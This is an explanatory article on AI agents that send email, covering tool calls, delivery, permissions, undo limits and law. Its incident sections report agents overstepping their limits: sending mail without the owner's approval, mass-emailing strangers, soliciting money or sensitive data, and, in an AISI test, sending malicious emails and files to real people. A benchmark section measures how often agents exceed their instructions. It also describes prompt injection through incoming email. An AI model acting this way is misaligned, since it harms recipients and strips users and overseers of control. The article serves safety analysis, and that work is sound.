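# AI agents that send email: checking recipients, domains and content, and staging messages before they leave

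## What happens when an AI agent sends an email?

An email agent is software that uses a language model to work in a mailbox. It can search for messages, summarise a thread, draft a reply and, if the user or their employer allows it, send mail. *Agent* here means a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. A chatbot only writes an answer, while in older mail automation, such as newsletters and out-of-office replies, a programmer decides in advance what to send and to whom.

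*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical email agent into three parts. The language model reads and produces text. The framework, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, is ordinary program code that assembles what the model reads and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The email service, such as Gmail or Microsoft's Exchange Online, stores and sends the messages. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so everything it reads there and everything it sends passes through the framework.

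### From the request to the tool call

Suppose a user types "send Anna the third-quarter figures". Before the model generates any text, the framework assembles its context, which Wu and colleagues write as C = ⟨P, I, M, Ω⟩ (subscripts omitted). P is the developer's standing instructions, I is the user's request, M is the mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far, and Ω is the set of available tools. M can start out empty and grows with each search, so the same request can lead to different actions depending on which emails the searches return.

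The model acts through *tool calls*. A tool call is a structured request by the model, such as send_email with its arguments, which ordinary software then executes. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. For Anna's figures the exchange might go like this:

1. The framework sends the model the request, along with a description of each tool and the fields it takes.
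2. The model returns a search_email call for messages that mention Anna.
3. The framework runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
4. The model finds an address in an old thread, searches again for the figures and turns up a spreadsheet.
5. The model returns a send_email call.
6. The framework executes the call and reports the outcome. The model has no more calls to make, and tells the user that the figures are on their way.

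The call in step 5 would look roughly like this:

```
send_email
  to:           anna.keller@example.com
  cc:           (none)
  subject:      Third-quarter figures
  body:         Hi Anna, the Q3 figures are attached. Best, Tom
  attachments:  q3_figures_final.xlsx
```

Every value in the call is text that the model produced. The model copied the address from something it had read or, in a bad case, made it up, even though the address looks like a database entry. If two people named Anna appear in the mailbox, the model chose between them in step 4, and the finished call doesn't show that there was a choice.

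The searches in steps 2 and 4 change only the agent's own working state, but the send_email call changes something outside it. Programmers call such a change a *side effect*. A model needs a tool to send an email, though it can write one without any.

The developer chooses the tools and their fields, which determines how much the model fills in. A general sending tool accepts any address, while a reply tool can accept just a thread and a body, with the code finding the recipient from the thread. An agent with no email tool can still send email if it can control a desktop or a browser, because it can open webmail and press Send. Anthropic also publishes tools for this kind of control. The tool call that sends the email is then a mouse click, with no recipient field for other software to inspect.

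### From the tool call to Anna's mailbox

After the model emits the call, ordinary code turns the arguments into a request to the email service and attaches a stored credential, usually an access token that the service issued when the user connected the account. Microsoft's sendMail operation takes the recipients, subject, body and attachments as structured data, and the token goes in a separate authorization field. The framework can fill in that field itself, so the model doesn't need to see the token.

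Microsoft lists seven steps for sending an email through Outlook and Exchange Online, and the calling program takes part only in the first. In that step, the service saves the message in the sender's Drafts folder and returns the code "202 Accepted". A transport service then picks up the message, converts it to the standard internet format and moves the original to Sent Items. It examines the recipients' addresses and applies the policies set by the company's administrators only after that. A policy might reject the message for its content or store a copy. The transport service then passes a copy to each next destination, and if an address is undeliverable, the sender gets a report by email.

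The "202 Accepted" code means that the service has taken the request, and Microsoft warns that it does not mean processing is complete. An agent that treats the code as success may tell the user that Anna has the figures when a policy has since blocked the message. The failure notice arrives as an ordinary email, which the agent will find only if it checks the inbox again. A copy in Sent Items doesn't show that the message was delivered either, because the service saves it there before applying the policies.

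If Anna's mailbox is on another organisation's system, the message crosses the internet by SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending server looks up the domain in Anna's address (the part after the @), finds a host that accepts mail for that domain, connects to it and transmits the message. Once the receiving server has replied with a success code after the message data, it must either deliver the message or report that it could not. Klensin (2025), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, calls this a "formal handoff of responsibility". The message is then on a machine that neither the agent nor its user controls, and nobody on the sending side can reliably recall it.

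The model's own control covers a fairly short stretch of this path.

| Point on the path | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|
| What the model reads before it acts | The user, the framework, and anyone who has written to the mailbox |
| Whether to send, to whom, with what text and attachments | The model, within the fields that the tool offers |
| Whether the call runs as the model wrote it | The framework's code |
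| Which account sends, and whether it may | The stored credential and its permissions |
| Company mail policy, routing | The sender's email service |
| Final delivery, spam filtering, forwarding | The recipient's email service |

Any check on outgoing mail has to run at one of these points, and the choice determines what information the check can use. Code in the framework can have access to the user's request and the source of an address, while the company's mail server normally receives only a finished message.

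### Headers and envelope

Mail servers use a message's envelope, not the To line that Anna sees, to decide where to deliver it. In SMTP, as Klensin sets it out, a mail object has an envelope and content. The *envelope* holds an originator address, to which error reports go, and one or more recipient addresses. The content consists of *headers* (From, To, Cc, Subject and so on) followed by a body. The postal service likewise delivers a paper letter to the address on its envelope, regardless of the "Dear Anna" inside.

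The envelope and the message headers usually agree, because the email service creates the envelope from the message's recipient fields. But they differ in some ordinary cases. A Bcc recipient is on the envelope but not in the headers that everyone else sees. A message to a mailing list has a single address in its To line, and the list's server then sends it in new envelopes to every subscriber. The From line can also differ from the originator address on the envelope, and both legitimate bulk-mail services and forgers use this.

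Software that checks an agent's email has to account for how the message is formatted. Microsoft's sendMail accepts a message either as structured fields, from which a program can read the recipients directly, or as one encoded block in MIME, the standard format for email with attachments. A MIME block's headers are inside the encoding, so a check that reads only the structured recipient fields would find no recipients.

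### Permission to read, to draft and to send

Before an agent can do any of this, a user or an administrator has to grant it access. Email services divide access into separate permissions, which Google calls scopes. Permission to read exposes the mailbox to the model but does not by itself allow the agent to send messages. Permission to draft lets the agent save an unsent message in the mailbox, where a person may review it before it is sent. Permission to send lets the agent send messages to other people.

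Microsoft requires one permission, Mail.ReadWrite, to create an email draft and another, Mail.Send, to send it. If an administrator grants an agent Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, the agent can write drafts, but its credential doesn't allow it to send them.

Google offers read-only and send-only scopes for Gmail, but it describes the scope for drafts as "Manage drafts and send emails." Google's *Method* page on creating drafts lists three scopes that allow it, and all three also allow sending, so none of them gives a developer a credential that can draft but not send.

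Google's own Gmail tools for agents run on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside services. Google lists tools for searching, reading and labelling mail and one for creating drafts, but none for sending; the user is supposed to review the draft and send it from Gmail. The setup still asks for the drafts scope, so its access token could be used to send mail, but the agent has no tool for doing so. That seems adequate as long as the model can reach Gmail only through those tools. It would be much weaker if the agent could also run commands on the machine that stores the token, because a short script could then use the token to call Gmail directly.

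Some products add their own switch. In OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, a company's Microsoft administrator approves the permissions, but the actions stay off until a ChatGPT workspace administrator separately enables them. All of these are standing permissions, which determine whether the agent may send email at all but not whether anyone has agreed to this particular message to Anna.

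### Whose account the message leaves from

Many agents work in a person's own email account. Anthropic's connector page *Gmail* lists send_message, reply and forward among the tools Claude can use once a user has linked a Gmail account, along with tools for searching and reading threads. Such an agent can draw on years of private correspondence, and its emails arrive under the person's name, so the recipient will assume that the person wrote them.

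A company can instead give the agent its own address, such as assistant@example.com. That mailbox contains only what people have sent or forwarded to it, so the agent has less to leak. Recipients may also notice that they are corresponding with software. A customer-service bot sends from a company address, such as support@example.com, mostly to outsiders who wrote in first and who will tend to treat its answers as official.

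A mailbox setting can determine whether recipients see that one user sent an email for another. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* distinguishes two permissions that let a signed-in user send from a shared address like sales@. The recipient's mail program indicates that one user sent the message for another under "Send on Behalf", but not under "Send As". OpenAI also lets ChatGPT send plain-text emails from shared addresses where company settings allow it.

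Microsoft also lets a program run on its own credential, with no user signed in. According to Microsoft, if an administrator has consented to Mail.Send for such a program, it can send mail as any user in the organisation. A developer can set the sender in code, but if the tool has a "from" field, the model fills it in.

### Prompt injection

An email agent reads text written by strangers and can also write to strangers. *Prompt injection* is text in material the agent reads, such as an incoming email, that steers the agent as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved emails together, as text, and nothing in the model reliably stops an email from acting as a request. While looking for Anna's address, the agent might open a message from an unknown sender that contains a line about forwarding the latest financial report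 to an outside address. A person would find that odd, but the model may treat it as part of the job and emit a well-formed send_email call, which the framework executes like any other unless there is a further check. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only the victim's email address, controls only the content of an email, and has not broken into the device, the account or the mail server. The agent's permissions limit the damage, so an agent that can only read and draft cannot mail the report to anyone. Google advises users of its Gmail tools to avoid having an agent process emails from unverified sources, but this is hard to do when anyone can write to the inbox.

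## Why is a sent email harder to contain than most tool calls?

Most of the tools that developers offer to agents only read things. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by whether anyone could reverse a successful call. They labelled 333 as having no outside effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI's suggestions, his ratings matched the labels for only 75 of 148 tools. In 67 of the 73 mismatches, he rated the tool harder to undo than its label indicated.

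Agents can take many actions that they can't undo, but a single send_email call combines several hazards that other tools mostly have only one or two of.

### The recipient's server holds the copy

Suppose Tom's agent picks the wrong Anna and emails the third-quarter figures to a supplier instead of a colleague. Once the supplier's server has accepted the message, deleting the copy in Tom's Sent Items doesn't remove Anna's.

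Gmail's "Undo" button works by briefly delaying the email, so that Google can cancel it before it leaves. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists a "cancellation period" of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) gives the default as five. After that there is no other way to recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, which is written for the university's own Gmail users. The button also appears in the Gmail window just after a person clicks Send, so it is little use for an email that an agent sends while nobody is watching.

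Outlook's recall feature does more, because it deletes messages that have already arrived. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) explains how it works:

1. The sender chooses "Recall This Message", and Outlook sends a special recall message to every recipient.
2. Exchange Online intercepts the recall message and tries to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox in the cloud.
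3. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, Exchange Online keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

An older version of Outlook's recall feature ran inside the recipient's copy of Outlook and could not remove a message that the recipient had already read. Microsoft gives its success rate as "about 50%" in one place and 40% in another, compared with more than 90% for the cloud version. In a later reply to readers, Microsoft said that 98% of the millions of daily recalls succeeded.

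Those figures are good evidence that recall can work, but they are of little use for judging Tom's problem because they cover only the recalls that people attempt. Microsoft attributes less than 0.02% of the failures to recipients outside the organisation, presumably because few people try a recall that cannot work. A recall counts as a "success" when the message is deleted. By default, the cloud version deletes even messages that have been read, so Anna may have studied the figures in the email before it was deleted.

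Even inside one company, recalling an email doesn't always remove every copy. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, recall can't remove a message that a recipient has forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, and it doesn't work on mailboxes hosted on a company's own Exchange servers. If the recipient's mailbox is under a litigation hold, the recalled message still turns up in legal searches.

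Recall between organisations is new. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) scheduled it for August and September 2026. The feature is off by default, and the recipient's administrators have to turn it on and list each outside organisation whose recalls they will accept. For Tom, recall can work only if the supplier uses Microsoft 365 and had enabled the feature and listed Tom's company before the mistake. If the message went to a Gmail or Proton address, the sender "can do nothing about it", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

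### The message carries the sender's name

When Tom's agent sends an email from his account, Anna will assume it is from Tom. Software that detects forged senders won't flag it, because it did come from his account. If Tom approves invoices, a message from his agent saying "please pay this one today" carries his authority.

Some evidence suggests that the sender's identity affects whether an email is trusted, though it concerns agents reading email rather than people. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, found that requests for confidential data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from the team lead or the agent user's direct manager. The agents rejected requests from unknown addresses however the attacker framed them. In one test, however, an agent compared new configuration values from a highly trusted sender with five other local sources and flagged the email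 as suspected fraud.

If this holds more widely, an attacker who can steer the agent in a manager's mailbox is much better placed than one who can only send email from outside the organization, because the attacker's messages come from an address that colleagues and their agents already trust.

### Free text can carry anything out

A tool that deletes a file takes a path, and one that pays a supplier takes an account, an amount and perhaps a short reference. The send_email tool takes text of almost any length, attachments and, in its general form, any email address. The agent can put anything it has read in the body, and a call containing a customer list is as well formed as one containing only "Hi Anna".

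The danger therefore depends on what the agent read earlier as much as on the sending tool. Waghmare and Sufi's software applies a rule across the whole session. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any later call that could carry data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an allowlist. An agent can't leak private data it hasn't read, but an email agent usually starts a task by searching the mailbox.

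An agent can also leak data through a web request, because the address can contain data even though fetching a page looks like reading. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs against several approval rules, and in 29 runs they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every write would have paused 18 of those actions. Their session rule would have paused all 29, and the extra 11 all came from treating web retrieval as a possible leak. The recordings covered only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested the rules on a live agent, so the result shows that data can leak through web requests but not how often it does.

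### One call can reach many people

An email's "to" field accepts a mailing list as readily as one person's address. *The Reply-All That Wasn't*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a contact search that returns both karen@, which reaches Karen, and karen-team@, which reaches her whole team. The post also suggests that agents lean towards group addresses because these are short, memorable and near the top of search results. That is plausible, but the post provides no measurements.

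Some mailing lists have no fixed members. Exchange Online supports "dynamic distribution groups", whose membership is set by a filter on the company directory, and Office 365 for IT Pros gives "All mailboxes" as one of the ready-made filters. The service works out the members from the current directory, so an agent that emails the same address a month later may reach different people. A single message can also have many recipients. In 2023 Microsoft said its recall report was "currently limited" to about 50,000 recipients per message and that it planned to raise the limit.

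Recipients can then pass the message on, and the sender has no way of seeing how far it travels.

### Replies come back to the agent

Unlike a file deletion, an email can get a reply. The reply lands in the mailbox, and an agent whose job is to handle incoming mail will read it and may act on it. If the agent emails the wrong Anna and she answers "Thanks! Could you send the forecast as well?", it may treat the request as part of its job and disclose the forecast too.

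That exchange can go wrong even if nobody in it has bad intentions. An attacker makes it worse, because each email the agent sends gives the attacker another chance to reply, now within a conversation the agent has joined. If the recipient also uses an agent, the two can email each other without a person reading the messages until something has gone wrong.

### What a sent email does in law

Deleting Tom's copy doesn't remove the legal effects either. Three kinds of rule matter most here.

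American law accepted long before language models that software can commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Section 101(h) of the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (2000) similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

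This removes the defence that no human saw the message, though a careless sentence still has to meet the ordinary requirements of offer and acceptance to form a contract. The condition about attribution leaves room for argument, especially where a stranger's prompt injection caused the agent to send the offer, a case neither statute addresses. Section 10 of the model law lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent escape the result in certain circumstances. A party whose own agent made the mistake has no matching right under that section and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

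**Personal data.** An email sent to the wrong person can be a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), which defines the term to include accidental disclosure of personal data resulting from a breach of security. Article 33, as adopted, requires the responsible organisation to notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

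Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. That is awkward when an agent sends email unattended, because the organisation may learn of the mistake only when a recipient mentions it. A quick recall might reduce the risk to the people affected, but Article 33 still requires the organisation to document the breach.

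The US CAN-SPAM Act (2003) applies to any email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, even if only one is sent. The email needs accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out, and the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. The EU is stricter. Article 13 of its ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, with an exception for a company's existing customers. An agent told to "follow up with some leads" could break these rules with its first message, and without access to the opt-out list, it could email people who have opted out.

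### Is sending just an ordinary write operation?

Not everyone treats sending as special. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls before they run, and PolicyLayer's *send-email* rates a sending tool for Apple Mail "medium risk". It describes sending as "a reversible write operation" that is neither financial, destructive nor executable code, though it concedes that an agent could impersonate the user or write to unintended recipients. The rule it recommends is a limit of 30 emails a minute. That would stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending hundreds of emails a minute, but it still allows 1,800 an hour, and it doesn't look at who receives them or what they contain. (Customers can also choose to block the tool or require approval.)

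"Reversible" here may mean only that sending adds something to the mail system without overwriting anything. That's true, and if Tom deletes the copy in Sent Items, his mailbox looks much as it did before. MCP servers can describe their tools with "hints" on whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive and whether it deals with the outside world. A developer could honestly mark a sending tool as non-destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes, a non-destructive tool came out as restorable if its developer had also marked it as closed to the outside world, and as irreversible otherwise. The rating can therefore depend on one setting that has nothing to do with deletion.

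"Reversible" might instead mean that the sender can put things right with another email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take roughly this view. They call a sent email "compensable", meaning that no exact undo exists but a follow-up action, such as a correction, can leave matters in an acceptable state. They reserve "irreversible" for things like a settled payment. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, come down on the other side. Their system scores each action from 0 to 1 for how well someone could reverse it, and gives any "external side effect" a zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step:

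φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in the sequence π

One external effect therefore brings the whole sequence to zero, however easily someone could undo the rest.

The two groups disagree less than it may seem, because they are asking different questions. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the agent can still meet the user's wishes after a change of plan, and a correction does that when the email gave the wrong meeting time. But a correction only adds to what the recipient knows, so it can't make Anna forget a list of salaries.

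Waghmare and Sufi offer a more exact test, with three requirements for true restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The user can put it back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An unread internal email is arguably reversible if Exchange deletes it in time, but once an email reaches another company, Tom needs the supplier's cooperation to undo it, and the supplier has already received the figures. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when someone can delete the stored message. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* that messages and payments often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own the things it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed expose any mechanism for rolling back what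 an agent has done.

"Medium risk" is easier to defend than "reversible", because severity and reversibility are separate. An email saying "Thanks, got it" can't be unsent any more than a leaked contract can, but it harms nobody. If most of an agent's emails are like that, a medium rating may be fair on average. But a rate limit only makes sense as the main safeguard if the danger comes from the number of emails, and a single email to the wrong Anna was enough to cause harm.

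### Files, documents, payments and public posts

File edits can be easier to undo than a sent email, but undoing them can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files and then restored them from saved copies, without which there would have been nothing to restore. This worked in all four cases where nobody had changed the file since the edit. In the four cases where a colleague had later added work in a separate paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that work, while a more careful merge preserved it.

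| Action | Can the user undo it? | Reach | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Yes, if a backup exists | People who need the file | The owner and colleagues |
| Editing a shared document | Usually, though a crude rollback can erase later work | People with access | The owner, co-editors and readers who relied on the wrong text |
| Paying money | Sometimes, through a refund or dispute that depends on the payee or a bank | Usually one payee | Mainly the payer |
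| Posting publicly | The user can delete the original, but not other people's copies | Potentially anyone | The poster and anyone the post names or misleads |
| Sending email outside the organisation | Rarely; a correction or a request to delete is usually all that is left | Every recipient, list members included, and anyone they forward it to | The sender, the recipients and third parties whose data it contains |

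Payments and public posts share much of this problem. A settled payment can be as final as an email and cost far more, and a post can reach more people under the same name. But a payment has an amount, so a company can cap it at $500 and know roughly the most it can lose on one call. No field in a send_email call measures the possible damage, so the company can't set a comparable cap.

A public post also contains free text and can leak just as much, but the owner or a colleague may notice it within minutes, and the owner can take down the original. A bad email goes privately to people who may have good reason to act on it, and the sender's colleagues may never see it. Text messages and chats with outsiders are similar to email in all these ways. Chat within one company is easier to contain because the company's own service holds every copy.

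Email also combines every part of the problem in one connection, because the mailbox stores private material, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send to anyone. An agent that pays invoices or posts to a company's page would need more tools to have all three.

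## What has gone wrong when agents could send email?

There are still few public reports of agents sending emails they shouldn't have, and the evidence ranges from screenshots of a deleted post to a government institute's investigation of its own test. The incidents also have different causes and need different remedies. Asking the account's owner first might have stopped an email the owner never wanted, but it doesn't help a stranger whose inbox fills with messages the owner was happy to send.

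### Emails the owner had not agreed to

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, was trying out Instinct, a personal assistant still in private testing. She reported that it sent an email from her connected account without asking her first. The email was innocuous, but she said the episode broke her trust, and she disconnected Instinct from her email. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

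This information comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), which relies on a single TechCrunch article, so it is one person's report. The report is fairly credible, because Stanton could see her own account, and the company didn't deny what she said in its reply, as the database summarises it. But the entry includes neither the email nor her settings, so Instinct may have ignored a rule, or Stanton may have given it general permission to send without realising.

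The story grew as others retold it. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, a summary of the TechCrunch article, still reports one user and one email. But an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* describes Instinct sending "emails", in the plural, and reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. The second claim seems to come from another tester, Claire Vo, who found Instinct summarising her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct had kept copies of older emails, and nobody has confirmed that it still had access to her inbox. Someone counting entries across these trackers could easily count Stanton's one email as several.

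The evidence that ChatGPT emailed the FBI is much weaker. In September 2026 an X user shared a screenshot from a Reddit user, who said that ChatGPT had sent the email from a linked Gmail account without warning or offering to proofread it. Hindustan Times covered the claim in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, but said it could not verify it. The Reddit post has since disappeared, though screenshots are still online.

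The main evidence in those screenshots is ChatGPT's own account. ChatGPT wrote that it had searched Gmail for FBI contacts, written and sent the email, and received a "SENT" confirmation, and that it had "crossed a serious line". But a language model can produce a detailed apology for something that never happened, especially when a user has just accused it. A copy of the email or a log of the tool call would be far better evidence, and the newspaper mentions neither.

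The story could be true, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT tools that send email. One commenter was therefore wrong to call it fake on the grounds that ChatGPT can only chat, but nobody has shown that it happened. It is also unclear what the user had typed beforehand, and a model could treat a careless or sarcastic remark about the FBI as a request.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes a better-attested case of an agent acting without the approval its owner had demanded, but that agent deleted emails rather than sending them.

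### Emails the operator allowed and the recipients did not want

In February 2026, Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, gave an agent called ColonistOne the job of marketing TheColony.ai, a social media platform for AI agents. He gave it a GitHub account and an email address. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September, mostly to researchers in fields such as ecology and philosophy. A typical email described something that had gone wrong in the agent's own work, then asked whether the agent had reinvented a known result and, if so, what it should read. Around 50 of the emails pitched stories to journalists.

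Parnell had not expected the agent to send emails, but he let it continue because, he told the newspaper, he wanted to give it "creative autonomy". He had given the agent an email address and was content with how it used the address, so no approval rule failed.

About 60 researchers replied, or just under 3%. Some were angry or told the agent not to write again, while others engaged with it or tried to break it. One professor complained directly to Parnell, who had found the agent polite and compliant with all the rules. The agent then emailed the professor to say that this was the wrong "escalation strategy".

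In written answers to the newspaper, the agent said that it sent each email to one named researcher, disclosed that an AI had written it, sold nothing and could send no more than 50 emails a day. These details are hard to check, partly because the detailed session logs disappear after 30 days. The reason the emails stopped is also unknown, because the agent's notes contain neither a decision to stop nor an instruction from Parnell.

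If the figures are right, the agent averaged about 23 emails a day, well under its cap. Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run it, so each email cost him at most about 15 cents, even if the agent did nothing else. If each recipient spent only a minute on the email, which is a guess, that adds up to about 36 hours of the recipients' work. The US rules on commercial email might not apply, since the emails apparently weren't selling anything, although Parnell had set the agent up to do marketing.

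The iLands case shows the same problem with many agents instead of one. iLands is a platform, launched publicly on 27 July 2026, where people create agents that have their own memory and goals and can earn tokens by offering services. Many of these agents looked for customers by emailing strangers. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of the offers that he and a colleague at 404 Media received:

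- fact-checking an article for $20
- describing surveillance footage from cameras exposed on the internet
- explaining, for a fee, what an AI agent is
- a story tip that agents are selling and almost nobody is buying

Three more emails arrived during the few hours the reporters spent writing the article. This is the best-documented case of unwanted agent email so far, because the reporters published screenshots of their inbox and the company acknowledged the problem.

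The most widely quoted count of emails from iLands agents comes from Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness. He first posted that he had received at least 30, then told 404 Media that it was roughly 40 over about a week. Mint (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, gives his count as more than 50 in one week. These are one recipient's estimates at different times, and nobody else seems to have checked them. Sebo is also far from a typical recipient. Nearly all the emails began with his research, which suggests that agents looking for someone interested in AI minds kept finding him.

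Limiting how many emails each agent can send would do little about this. iLands showed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September. If 50 of them each send Sebo one email, he gets 50 emails. The limit of 30 emails a minute that PolicyLayer recommends wouldn't catch this, and it wouldn't have caught ColonistOne either. Only the platform can detect that many agents have chosen the same address.

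iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." The company added an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed can block all iLands emails. Tang said it was still reviewing rate limits, ways for recipients to stop further contact, and checks for several agents writing to the same person. It could have built all of these before the launch. Nobody may have told the agents to email Sebo, but the company had given them a need for money and a way to write to strangers.

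Some of the emails asked recipients for sensitive data or money. An agent asked Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology for data on potentially fraudulent research papers. It identified itself as AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he didn't know where it would end up. Another agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a portrait for $20 and described the payment as vital to its survival. According to Mint, iLands co-founder Lijin Chen said the company could not guarantee that it would always stop malicious conduct, especially if users encouraged it.

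Some unsolicited emails may come from agents that don't use anyone's mailbox. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) printed two emails he had received from senders who described themselves as autonomous agents. The first sender claimed to have set up its own mail server and to have had six of its seven outgoing messages accepted. The post shows that Schneier received the emails, but a person could have written them or told an agent exactly what to do. If the claim is true, it matters for anyone designing checks, because a check built into a company's send_email tool never runs when an agent sends through its own mail server.

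### Tests that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations. The exercise was supposed to take place on a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the open internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

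Email was one of several channels used. AISI's public summary describes messages and files sent through an online file-transfer service but doesn't mention email. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes a passage from AISI's longer technical report that describes "targeted emails containing malicious content". It also reproduces a diagram from the report that lists emails to two maintainers of an open-source project, along with five file transfers.

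The attempts failed. A maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says some actions had a limited effect and that only human vigilance prevented a worse result in several cases.

The test conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

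One condition is fairly ordinary, though. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it did not anticipate that they would use it to contact people. A developer might give a coding agent internet access for the same reason, without deciding whether it may send email. AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rather than by checking outgoing messages. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of that alert, but the activity had started three days earlier.

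### How often agents exceed their instructions

Outsiders can also take control of an agent. In a 2025 study, since revised, Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 of the real email applications they tested, and 22 vendors have formally acknowledged the risk.

An agent can go beyond its instructions without an attacker, and a study from October 2026 tries to measure how often this happens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill. They proceeded as follows:

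1. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised.
2. They turned each case into a "contract" 𝒜 = (I, 𝒞, 𝒪). I is the user's instruction, 𝒞 lists what would count as completing the task, and 𝒪 lists the actions that would exceed the instruction.
3. They varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in all. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the one the user asked about, or a malicious text.
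4. They ran each task on simulated services, where the agent could complete the task properly but could also take the forbidden action. A simulated user answered questions if the agent asked any.
5. They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, which makes 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged the logs.

The main result is the share of runs in which the agent took at least one action listed in 𝒪:

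1,315 / 6,864 ≈ 19.2%

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing it did not show that they had behaved well. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under pressure from a malicious text (17.6%). Filtering out malicious emails would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved.

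The simulated services include an email client, and the judging instructions refer to logs of sent emails and their attachments. But Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate rate for email, so 19.2% is not the share of emails that an agent sends without authority.

One of their tasks shows how hard such a rate would be to define. A user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent was forbidden to send the user's full records, which include guest lists and venue access codes. It sent the dates, but added the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the AI judge counted the additions as harmless context. The two disagreed on only 3 of the 100 runs that the human reviewed, but such small additions are easy to make in an email.

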